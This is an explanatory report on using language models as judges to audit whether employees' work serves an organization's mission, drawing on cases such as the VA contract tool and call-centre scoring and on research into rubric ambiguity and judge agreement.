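# Using language models to audit whether staff act in line with an organization's mission

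## What a mission audit is and where models already judge staff

A mission statement is an organization's short written description of its purpose. A mission audit is a check of whether its staff's work serves that stated purpose. People can do this by reading files and asking questions, a few cases at a time. A language model, a program that reads and writes text, can review far more cases. An organization can give it the mission statement and the written records of everyone's work, and ask it to judge each piece.

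Co-op Legal Services, the legal arm of a British grocery and funerals group, already does something close to this. In October 2026 The Guardian reported that the firm uses an OpenAI system to record and score calls between its staff and people seeking advice about probate, wills and estates. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, and managers use the resulting pass and fail scores to analyse employees' performance (Rose, 2026, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*). The firm had introduced the system for dozens of staff over the previous two months, and uses it partly to boost sales (bdnews24, 2026, *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call*).

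A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". An anonymous member of staff, possibly the same person, told the newspaper that the software now monitors "absolutely every word that you say", which was nothing like having someone listen in occasionally for compliance. The firm rejects the whistleblower's description. In a reply that Rose gives at length, it says AI lets it review all customer conversations, coach staff better and keep meeting the requirements of the solicitors' regulator. It also says it had received no formal complaint or grievance, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative mention of the system. The system was about two months old, so the survey is weak evidence either way. The firm adds that the tool supports staff and does not make decisions. In Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), Caoilionn Hurley, the managing director responsible,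 says human judgment and accountability remain central to every client relationship.

The firm describes a test of service standards, covering consistency, empathy and the regulator's rules. A mission audit would go further and assess whether the call served the organization's purpose. A call can meet the standards without doing so. For example, a call handler could greet a widow kindly, explain probate correctly and pass on all 50 points, but still sell her a service she did not need.

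### The parts of a mission audit

Suppose a housing charity's mission statement is "We keep tenants in their homes." A model cannot apply that sentence directly to a phone call, so someone first has to derive criteria from it. A criterion is one testable sentence, such as "The adviser looked for at least one way for the tenant to stay before discussing a move." Someone also has to choose the records, which are the texts the model gets about a person's work, such as call transcripts, case notes, messages and reports. The model then serves as a model judge, scoring or classifying each record against the written criteria. If it finds that a piece of work, or a person's work as a whole, departs from the mission, the audit produces a flag. A person then decides what the flag means and whether anything should follow from it. Some flags will be false flags, meaning that the flagged work does serve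 the mission. For example, the charity's audit might well flag an adviser who helped a tenant leave a violent partner.

*VIAS* (2026), a research paper on steering language models toward an organization's values, contains a judge of roughly this kind. The judge is a model instructed to act as a strict compliance auditor. It receives a workplace scenario, a list of organizational values with definitions, and a description of an action, and must answer "complies", "violates" or "unclear" for each value. In the sample output, a single action complies with Privacy, violates Integrity and is unclear on Innovation.

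A mission audit could use two features of that format. Giving a separate verdict on each value keeps a strong result on one from hiding a breach of another. Allowing the verdict "unclear" helps when the record doesn't settle a case, because a forced choice between pass and fail would make the model flag or clear someone on missing information. The model is also instructed to judge only what the action does and to ignore stated intentions. This is convenient in an experiment but harder to defend with staff, because an adviser who tried to save a tenancy and failed differs from one who never tried.

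### How it differs from other checks on staff

Suppose one of the charity's advisers takes 200 calls in a month. Productivity tracking counts the calls. A compliance audit checks whether the adviser broke any rules, for instance by discussing a case with a landlord without the tenant's consent. A performance review assesses whether the advice was clear, prompt and correct. The adviser could do well on all three and still have spent the month helping tenants move out with little fuss, because that closes cases fastest. A mission audit would catch this because it checks whether the adviser's work is in line with the charity's mission.

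Real systems mix these up. Josh Bersin's *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?* (October 2024) recalls that around the early 2000s Juniper, a technology company, decided to base only 25% of an employee's appraisal on job output. The rest covered learning agility, relationships and "Alignment with Mission". So assessing staff against a mission is older than language models and has been part of ordinary performance reviews. By contrast, some new tools that appear to judge staff mostly detect words. Burger King announced in February 2026 that an assistant called Patty, connected to employees' headsets, would detect phrases such as "please" and "thank you". According to Tech Times UK, the company says the purpose is coaching and understanding service patterns, and that it does not score employees on particular phrases. Detecting a phrase takes far less interpretation than deciding whether a conversation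 served a mission.

An organization can also assess people against its mission before hiring them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* that OpenAI, whose stated goal is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, is piloting such an interview. It tests how candidates think and what they might contribute, whereas a mission audit examines what staff do once hired.

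### Why organizations want one

The most obvious reason to use a model is that it can review every case, while human review is slow and reaches only a few. Pannini and Benassi (2026) explain in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that supervisors in British call centres used to judge agents by listening to a sample of their calls, and that software can now analyse all of them. This can help an agent who would otherwise be judged on one unusually bad call. It also makes problems that recur across many calls easier to see. But wider coverage removes only the errors that come from sampling. If the model marks down a certain accent or a blunt manner, it will do so on every call, and averaging over thousands of calls will not remove the error.

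The other reason is that people who run or oversee organizations often suspect that their stated values do not guide the work. *Human Capital Risk in an AI World* (Diamante, Chan and London, 2026) lists signs an auditor might look for, such as gaps between actions, decisions and follow-through, incentives that encourage the wrong behavior, workarounds, and inconsistent treatment of customers. It gives no figure for how often stated values fail in this way. The worry is plausible, but its extent is unknown, so an organization that buys a mission audit for this reason would do well to have people read a few dozen files before assuming that it has the problem.

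### How widely models already judge staff

The broadest figures come from a 2025 survey by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and asked about "algorithmic management", meaning software that wholly or partly automates what managers do, including tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. About 90% of US managers said their firms had tools for evaluation, compared with an average of 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. The definition includes software that sets targets or keeps a leaderboard, much of which involves no AI. Across all the countries, firms were more willing to use such tools to reward good work (23%) than to punish poor work (14%). None of the fifteen uses listed in the survey concerns an organization's purpose.

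One of those uses, monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, does cover material that an audit would examine. In the United States 55% of firms monitor workers' conversations, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade-union summary of the same survey. More than 700 call-centre workers answered a survey by Pannini and Benassi in November 2025, and 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the emotional tone of a call. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that the resulting scores can change variable pay by up to 40%.

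Polls of managers and personnel staff give higher and lower numbers depending on what they ask.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder, mid-2025 | 1,342 US managers | 6 in 10 rely on AI for decisions about their direct reports |
| Headway, reported October 2026 | 1,000 managers | 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review |
| HiBob, November 2026 | HR professionals | AI informs performance ratings (64%), promotions (51%), pay rises (50%) and redundancies (42%) |

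The first row comes from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, which adds that more than one in five of these managers frequently let AI make the final decision without human input. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reports the Headway poll and says 41% admitted to something comparable in a similar survey a year before. Because the surveys were separate, the drop may not reflect a real change. The HiBob numbers appear in The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026). HiBob sells personnel software and Resume Builder is a commercial careers site, so both have some interest in a striking result. Still, at least a large minority of managers now seem to use AI somewhere in judging their staff. The polls do not show how much weight the AI's opinion carries, which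 varies a lot between employers. JPMorgan Chase lets managers use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations but forbids them to use it to assign scores or decide promotions, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025).

Language-model tools for judging staff began to cover values at least two years ago. In September 2024 Rippling, a business software company, launched Talent Signal, which read the work that new hires produced in their first 90 days: source code for engineers, customer emails and chats for support agents and, soon afterwards, call transcripts for salespeople. It sorted some new hires under labels such as "High Potential" and "Pay Attention" and linked each judgement to examples that a manager could check, according to Rippling's *Meet Talent Signal* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Rippling Introduces AI-Based Tool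 to Evaluate Worker Performance* (2024) gives an example of the feedback, which might encourage a support agent to acknowledge customers' emotions.

Josh Bersin says a company could also load its own rubric and have the tool evaluate people on company values such as collaboration or customer intimacy. As he describes it, this function would be most of a mission audit, but the evidence for it is thin. Rippling's announcement does not mention values, and Bersin, who was enthusiastic, had shared the stage with Rippling's chief operating officer at the launch.

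In August 2026, a magazine for internal auditors, who check an organization's controls from within, published a proposal by Diamante and colleagues to use AI to find decisions by senior leaders that are "misaligned with organizational values". Nearly all deployed systems instead assess call handlers, support agents and new hires. Diamante and colleagues attach conditions: auditors should question any personnel decision that rests on AI output without human review, require management to show that the AI's measures predict performance, and track employees' challenges until they are resolved. The article doesn't report any organization that has tried this.

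### Measuring agreement between judges

Auditors will want to know whether the model judge reaches the same verdicts as a careful person. Counting matches is misleading because two judges who both pass most cases will often agree by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from chance alone.

Say that judge A, a person, and judge B, a model, each rate the same 100 items.

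| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A fails | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 items, or 75%. Now suppose that they had handed out their verdicts at random, each keeping to the same totals. Both would pass an item 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, and both would fail it 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

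kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

The judges' 75% agreement is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when flags are rare, as one hopes they are in a mission audit. Two judges who each flag 5 items in 100 at random will still agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be roughly zero. A seller who quotes only percentage agreement has therefore told the buyer very little. Judges with a high kappa can still make the same mistakes, so close agreement doesn't show that they are right.

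### How close the evidence comes to a real mission audit

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which a model audited an organization's staff against its mission statement and someone then checked the verdicts. The remaining evidence is by analogy, and some analogies are much closer than others. The ranking below is based first on whether a case involved real staff, records and consequences, and second on whether the model was asked about purpose. A reader who thinks interpreting the mission is the hard part could reasonably rank *VIAS* higher.

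| Closeness | Kind of evidence | What it shares with a mission audit | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models scoring staff on the employer's own criteria (Co-op Legal Services, UK call centres, Talent Signal) | Real staff, their actual records, managers who act on the scores | A question about purpose; published error rates |
| 2 | Models judging contracts or grants against a stated goal | A question about purpose, with real consequences | A person's work as the thing under judgement |
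| 3 | Models judging workplace actions against listed values (*VIAS*) | The form of the question and of the verdict | Human staff: a model produced the actions |
| 4 | Studies of how accurately models rate people's work | Human work and a comparison with human raters | The mission |
| 5 | Comparisons of models' decisions with an organization's own | The organization's values as the yardstick | Staff, and any judgement of them |
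| 6 | General studies of models as judges, and of workplace monitoring | The judge in one case, the watched worker in the other | The combination |
| 7 | Adoption surveys | The setting | Any test of whether the judging works |

The 2025 email that asked US federal workers to list their week's work belongs near the top of the table because of its setting. The fifth row is based on *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compared models' decisions with organizations' decisions in two domains. Before any tailoring, the match between model and organization varied widely, and neither the model's price nor its scores on general benchmarks predicted it. The paper concludes that choosing a model means choosing among organizational value systems. If that carries over to judging staff, two charities with identical mission statements and criteria could get different flags because they use different models.

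A model judge's failure on one row of this table is better evidence about the rows below it than a success is. If the model misreads a simple service standard, there is little reason to trust it with "We keep tenants in their homes". But a model that applies the service standard perfectly may still fail on the mission, because it has to judge what the work was for, and a call transcript may not contain the answer.

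## Turning a mission statement into criteria a model can apply

When the criteria leave a question open, a model judge usually answers it anyway, and its verdict then reflects its own interpretation of the mission instead of the organization's. The best-documented failure of this kind happened in 2025 at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to military veterans, when a language model searched the department's contracts for ones to cancel.

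### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts, of which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, on March 17. The next day he wrote a tool that used a language model to sort the contracts. He instructed the model to "munch", meaning cancel, anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and it flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code, found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was to maintain a gene-sequencing device that helps researchers develop cancer treatments.

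The tool judged contracts, not staff, but an audit of the VA's own network engineers against "patient care" would have the same problem.

The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints ProPublica's analysis with much of the model's written instructions, or prompt. The prompt sorts contracts by how far removed they are from the patient. The model had to spare Level 0, which is direct patient care such as bedside nursing, and Level 1, which is necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. It had to flag Level 2 and above, which covers anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care". The prompt also lists 17 exceptions to spare, 23 "soft services" to flag, and the activities that count as direct patient care.

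The model flagged several contracts for office internet service. Its stated reason for one flag was that internet service is far removed from clinical care and that VA staff could probably provide it themselves. But a clinic that loses its connection soon has trouble treating patients. The prompt exempted IT infrastructure "directly supporting patient care" without defining "directly".

The model also flagged a contract for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. It marked every field for this contract "not found", then flagged it because it had no evidence of a link to care. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients", and the prompt listed "maintenance of critical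 medical equipment" as direct patient care. That rule did not help because the model had found no description of the work, and the prompt provided no verdict for missing information.

Another error came from a contradiction in the prompt. The prompt exempted audits of medical billing, but the model flagged one such contract as a "soft service", even though it also described the work as essential to accurate records and billing. The prompt listed both exceptions and soft services but had no rule for which list took precedence. The soft services also included "healthcare technology management", a common hospital term for looking after medical equipment, which the prompt exempted elsewhere.

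The model raised more than 500 flags because it classed the work as something VA staff could easily do themselves. That is a question of cost and staffing, and a contract can serve veterans well whether or not staff could do the work.

Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt. The published version has three clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and each makes the model flag more contracts. Lavingia guesses that someone at DOGE had complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found no clarification that dealt with a contract the model had wrongly flagged. A team that corrects only missed flags will tend to produce more false flags with each revision, and won't notice because nobody is collecting the false ones.

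Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes were made, and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He also said he knew other people would vet the list before any final decision, and that he would never recommend running the code and following its output. The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff review contracts several times before cancelling any. This defence is reasonable for a tool that chooses which contracts to read first, if people then read them carefully. For lists made before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica does not establish whether the people who vetted Lavingia's list worked under the same limits. If they did, they probably missed many false flags.

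### Writing the criteria

Drafters can guard against most of these errors in advance:

1. Split the mission statement into separate aims.
2. Define every term that two sensible colleagues could read differently.
3. Say which support work counts as serving an aim.
4. Rank the aims for cases where they conflict.
5. Add borderline examples, each with its verdict and the reason for it.
6. Test the draft on real cases with several judges, and revise it.

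Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a whole, so the case for it rests on evidence about the parts.

The VA shows why the aims need splitting, because it does much more than treat patients. When the department announced an earlier round of contract cancellations in February 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that the contracts helped process disability compensation, modernize a home loan program and provide burials, according to The Hospitalist. A VA employee who handled home loans perfectly would fail a test that mentions only patient care.

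A one-line mission can leave several aims unstated. Staff at a housing charity whose mission is "We keep tenants in their homes" would probably say they also care about a tenant's safety and wishes. If the criteria omit those aims, the model has no basis for clearing an adviser who helped a tenant move out to escape a violent partner.

The next step is to define the mission's terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have a single meaning with an unclear boundary. In the charity's mission, "home" is ambiguous because it could mean the tenant's present flat or any secure tenancy. "Keep" is vague because nobody has said for how long. Drafters have to choose a meaning for an ambiguous term. For a vague one, they can set a threshold, such as six months, or give examples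 on both sides of the boundary.

Undefined terms lead models to different decisions. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 customer-service scenarios built around unclear passages in Amazon's returns policy, such as the rule that items must be in "unused condition". Four models each played the service agent, and all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. Repeat runs of the same model matched 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. People who read a sample of the tasks also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were acceptable, so the policy's wording caused much of the disagreement.

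When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agent a definite rule for each unclear passage, its average rating for following the policy rose modestly, by 0.26 on a five-point scale. They chose the scenarios for their ambiguity, so models should disagree less on everyday cases. The models were also serving customers, which is a different task from judging a colleague's work.

The VA tool went most clearly wrong on support work. In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica reporters, says the tool rested on the assumption that anyone who isn't something like a bedside nurse is not directly involved in care. The VA does not operate that way. According to GAO's *VA Acquisition Management* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, the department has increasingly relied on contractors for management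 support and hospital maintenance as well as medical services.

A more useful test is whether a service named in the mission would stop or become unsafe if the work stopped and nobody replaced it. If so, the work counts. The test needs a time limit, because without one almost every job counts. Even cancelling an office party might eventually lead a nurse to leave the hospital. If the limit is only one day, hardly any support work counts.

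### When aims conflict

Suppose the charity has five criteria, and a call meets four of them. The adviser was polite, prompt and accurate and kept good notes, but never looked for a way for the tenant to stay. The criteria alone don't determine whether the call served the mission, but a model asked for one overall verdict will probably give one anyway.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge reaches a definite verdict that its rubric (a set of written criteria) doesn't support, without declaring the extra premise it needed. In the paper's example, a judge compares two answers to a question about getting to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way and stays within 12 words. If each of A's two strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of B's has 0.15, A wins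 by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

To see what judges do when criteria conflict, Pan and colleagues gave six openly available models the exact result on each of five criteria, so that the models had nothing to interpret. They told the models that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and that otherwise the judge must say the rubric doesn't settle the comparison. The instructions explicitly banned choosing the answer favoured by the majority of criteria. All six models got every clear case right, but on the 1,345 conflicts they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers to exclude choices that favoured whichever came first. In all 577 cases where a model chose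 the same answer in both orders, it was the one favoured by the majority of criteria.

An audit that worked this way would pass the charity's call because it met four criteria and failed only one. Each new criterion on courtesy or note-keeping would also make the audit less strict about the mission.

Models that reason before they answer do much better at following the rule, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgements, but the rule still has to be written down. When GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newer models, read the answers itself with no instruction about conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of them (29.8% of the 400) it did not state the premise it had used. With an explicit rule, it picked a winner in none. Pan and colleagues changed the output format along with the instruction, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

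A rule about priorities also won't correct a misreading. A further test used pairs of answers on which four people had all found the same conflict between criteria. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 judgements, because it had scored the individual criteria differently from the people and its scores showed no conflict.

These experiments compare two answers, whereas an audit normally judges one piece of work at a time. They are still relevant because any overall verdict has to combine the criteria somehow. Pan and colleagues advise either declaring the trade-off or withholding the verdict. To declare it, the charity could write: "The tenant's safety and informed wishes come before staying. Good manners and good notes never make up for failing to look for a way to stay." Anything those sentences don't settle should go to a person. An even simpler solution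 is to report each criterion separately, with no overall verdict.

### The contract test rewritten

A version of the VA test that follows the procedure might read like this:

> The contract serves the mission if its work does at least one of the following:
>
> - provides health care, benefits or burials to veterans;
> - supports one of those services, which would stop or become unsafe or unlawful within 30 days if the work ended and nobody replaced it;
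> - checks the quality, safety or honesty of one of those services.
>
> Administrative work counts if it meets any of these criteria. Ignore the price and whether VA staff could do the work. If the text does not show what the contractor does, answer "unclear". Quote the words you based your answer on.

Applying it by hand to contracts that ProPublica describes, and to the consultants' slides and minutes that the VA's secretary mocked in February 2025, gives these results:

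| Contract | Original test | Rewritten test | Reason under the rewritten test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices | Flag | Serves | Care and benefits claims would soon stop without it |
| Ceiling-lift upkeep, no description found | Flag | Unclear | A person has to open the full contract |
| Ceiling-lift upkeep, full text | Not run | Serves | Moving patients with uninspected lifts is unsafe |
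| Medical billing audit | Flag | Serves | It checks the honesty of a service |
| Consultants' slides and minutes | Flag, from its list of work to bring in-house | Does not serve | No service would stop |
| Gene-sequencer maintenance | Flag | Does not serve | No veteran's care would stop within 30 days |

The new test removes the three plainly false flags and still rejects the slides. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a drafter who already knows the cases will almost certainly write a test that gets them right. A fair trial would need contracts the drafter had never seen.

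The last row, the gene sequencer, is more informative. The sequencer supports research, and ProPublica notes that the VA uses contractors for research, among other things. The rewritten test omits research, so it flags the contract just as the original did, but with a better-sounding reason. Adding "or conducts medical research for veterans" would fix this case. The department has to decide whether research is part of its mission, because neither the drafter nor the model can settle that through more careful wording.

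Cases like this one make good borderline examples. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, summarize earlier studies of which rubric changes bring model judges closer to human ones. Representative examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to help. Complexity and letting a model elaborate the criteria tended to hurt. A few well-chosen cases with reasons are therefore likely to work better than the VA prompt's long, overlapping lists.

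It also helps to phrase every criterion so that "yes" means the work serves the mission. Han and Kim found a medical criterion that an answer met only if it did not ask the user follow-up questions. Two of their five judges passed an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. One of them correctly explained that the answer should fail, but then recorded that it met the criterion.

### Testing the draft with several judges

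Different judges can interpret even carefully worded criteria differently. The easiest way to check whether they do is to have several judges apply the draft criteria to the same real cases.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind on OpenAI's model spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The spec is long and detailed, but many of its principles are as broad as a mission statement's, such as "assume best intentions". Three models from different companies each read the whole spec and judged whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%.

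The judges' disagreements were mostly about what the principles meant. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude flagged it because leaving out established science breached the requirement to be factual. In another case, a response explained how banks assess loans. Claude passed it, but o3 flagged it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. No judge was stricter in every kind of case, so an auditor could not correct for the differences by adjusting one judge's pass mark.

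*SLR-Eval* (2026), by contrast, tests whether AI agents can find the flaws in real software design proposals. Models judge whether an agent's critique covers specific points that expert reviewers raised, each written as a self-contained yes-or-no criterion.

| | Zhang and colleagues | *SLR-Eval* |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Broad principles of conduct | Concrete points about a software design |
| Judges | Three models, one verdict each | Three models, three verdicts each |
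| Items judged | 5,000 responses | 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion |
| Agreement between pairs of verdicts | 68% to 77% | 94% on average |
| Kappa, for more than two verdicts | 0.42 | 0.84 |

Concreteness explains only part of the gap. The nine verdicts in *SLR-Eval* include repeats by the same model, which tend to agree. Its judges are also about a year newer, and checking a critique against a listed point is easier than interpreting a value. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to put values in conflict, which does not happen on most working days. Newer models still disagree, however. Han and Kim used five judges from the autumn of 2026, three of them small models, and found chance-corrected agreement of only 0.38 on criteria for medical conversations.

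Three models extracted candidate points for the concrete criteria from the expert discussions, and further passes merged them and checked that each made a single claim that a judge could answer yes or no. Researchers then reviewed all 1,709 remaining criteria, with two people checking each, and revised, split, merged or dropped 412 (24%) that had passed the automated checks. With the resulting criteria, a single model agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other (kappa 0.74 and 0.75) on a sample of 852 judgements. A charity with ten criteria could do the same review in an afternoon or two.

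Counting disagreements also makes it possible to measure how ambiguous a criterion is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, collect realistic cases and ask a varied group of raters two questions about each: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who answers "yes" and "no" scores 1, one who answers "no" and "yes" scores 0, and one who gives the same answer to both scores 0.5, because the policy has left that rater undecided. If the average score for a case is *x*, then

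disagreement = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

A case's ambiguity is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The policy's ambiguity is the average over all cases.

For a mission audit, the questions would be whether the criterion counts the work as serving the mission and whether it counts the work as departing from it. Suppose ten raters apply a draft criterion to three of the charity's calls. All ten say the first call serves the mission, eight say the second does, and five say the third does. The other raters say the call departs from the mission. The disagreement scores for the three calls are 0, 0.64 and 1, so the criterion's score is their average, 0.55. A new wording that scores 0.2 with the same raters and calls is clearer. Scores are comparable only when the cases and raters are the same, so an organization can use them to compare drafts but not to announce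 that its criteria are "0.2 ambiguous".

Models can stand in for the raters, with some loss. Dong and colleagues had a model judge 20 university speech policies as 30 different stakeholders, and compared the results with the judgements of 30 people per policy. The two rankings of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48, which is moderate and comes from a single subject area. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text is worked much worse. On a set of policies that the researchers had written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings were in almost the reverse of the right order. Drafters should therefore test their criteria by giving a model cases and seeing where the verdicts diverge, rather than by asking it whether the criteria are clear.

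Han and Kim had a model rewrite the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, without showing it any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and on chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

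The likely reason is that the disagreement shows a clause has two readings, but not which one the organization intended. If the editing model rewrites the clause so that "home" means the tenant's present flat, all five judges may adopt that meaning, although the charity's founders meant any secure home. The judges would then agree perfectly and wrongly flag the same advisers. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. For a mission audit, people who know the mission should rule on the disputed cases before anyone edits the wording.

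### What precision costs

Precise criteria produce consistent verdicts, but they can fail to capture the mission. Several models would probably agree on whether an adviser met the criterion "The adviser looked for at least one way for the tenant to stay before discussing a move." But an adviser can meet it by mentioning one hopeless option in passing, and would receive the same verdict as one who spends a week bargaining with the landlord.

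Zhang and colleagues found this in OpenAI's rules as well. When a user asked for instructions for making weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges rated all the responses equally compliant because the rules did not distinguish a useful refusal from a bare one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that when a model settles on one meaning for an open term, people may stop working out the meaning for themselves. They borrow an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Before rankings of US law schools became dominant, applicants worked out what they wanted from a legal education by reading about the schools' missions and visiting campuses. Once they had a ranking, they could skip this. Advisers who get a mission score every week might likewise stop arguing about what keeping someone at home involves. The worry is reasonable,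 though the paper is conceptual and does not measure this effect.

The better reason for loose wording is that it can cover cases nobody foresaw. A broad question about helping veterans, for example, might well have spared the gene sequencer. A weaker reason is that loose wording keeps the support of people with different views. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, and found no stable tendency for more ambiguous statements to win support across opposing groups. In a British experiment, more ambiguous statements drew less strong agreement and won over few opponents. The participants were members of the public discussing policy, so employees might react differently.

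A sensible compromise is to let only the narrow criteria produce flags, but also ask the model one broad question, such as "Did this work help the tenant in a way that the criteria miss?" Different models will answer this question differently, but that does little harm if the answers are used only to select records for a person to read. The same person should also read some of the records that passed every criterion, since some of those will show empty compliance.

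## Choosing the records, and the work that leaves none

However good its criteria, a model judge can assess only the text it receives. Suppose an adviser at the housing charity spends an afternoon teaching a new colleague to read eviction notices, then calms an angry landlord in a stairwell. Both probably keep tenants in their homes, but neither leaves a record. The audit's result therefore depends heavily on which records the organization chooses and how much of the work they cover.

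### Comparing the records

Nobody appears to have compared the kinds of records a mission audit could use, so the entries below are judgements based on how each kind is created.

| Record | What it covers | Cost | Privacy | Control by the audited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Whatever the person remembers and mentions | Low for the auditor, but takes everyone's time | Moderate: people choose what to disclose | Almost complete |
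| Messages and email | Coordination and some informal help | Low to collect, high to sort | Poor: private matters are mixed in | Partial: people can talk elsewhere |
| Tickets and case notes | Formal steps on assigned work | Very low: they already exist | Moderate: they contain clients' details | High: the person usually writes them |
| Call transcripts | Everything said on recorded lines | Moderate | Poor: they capture clients too | Low: only one side of the conversation |
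| Outcomes | Whether the tenant kept the home | High: someone has to follow up months later | Moderate | Low, but luck and other people matter |
| Colleagues' accounts | Help, teaching and prevention that others noticed | High: they need interviews or surveys | Moderate: they can sour relations | Low, though friendships matter |

Records that are easy to collect tend to be written by the person being audited. An adviser with thorough case notes will look better than an equally good one with brief notes, and some staff may inflate their notes once they know a model reads them. It is safer to pair each of these records with one that somebody else produces. For example, the charity could read an adviser's notes and also check whether the tenants still had their homes six months later. Outcomes alone can mislead too, because tenants may lose their homes when a landlord sells the building, even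 if the adviser's work was excellent.

The model should also receive each record in full, which the VA contract tool did not, or at least a clear warning that part of the record is missing.

### Five bullet points from every federal worker

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, the US government's human-resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), asked the whole federal workforce for self-reports in an email headed "What did you do last week?" Workers had until Monday night to reply with about five bullet points and copy in their manager. They were told not to send classified information, links or attachments, according to OPM's *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?* (Ezell, 2025). Elon Musk posted that he would treat silence as a resignation. The email contained no such threat, and that Monday OPM told agencies that replies were voluntary.

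Three people with knowledge of the system told NBC News that federal workers' replies would go into a language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". They said the email barred links and attachments for this reason (NBC Bay Area, *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*). If they were right, officials had planned something close to a mission audit of about two million people.

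Musk denied that a large language model would assess the replies. "No LLM needed here", he wrote, describing the email as basically a check that the employee had a pulse, as Baio reports in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*. OPM's Office of the Inspector General later found that a specialist's workstation held scripts to send the emails and "analyze responses" (*Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System*, 2025), which could mean anything from counting replies to running a model on them. Nobody has established that a model judged the replies, so the case is evidence about collecting records, not about scoring them.

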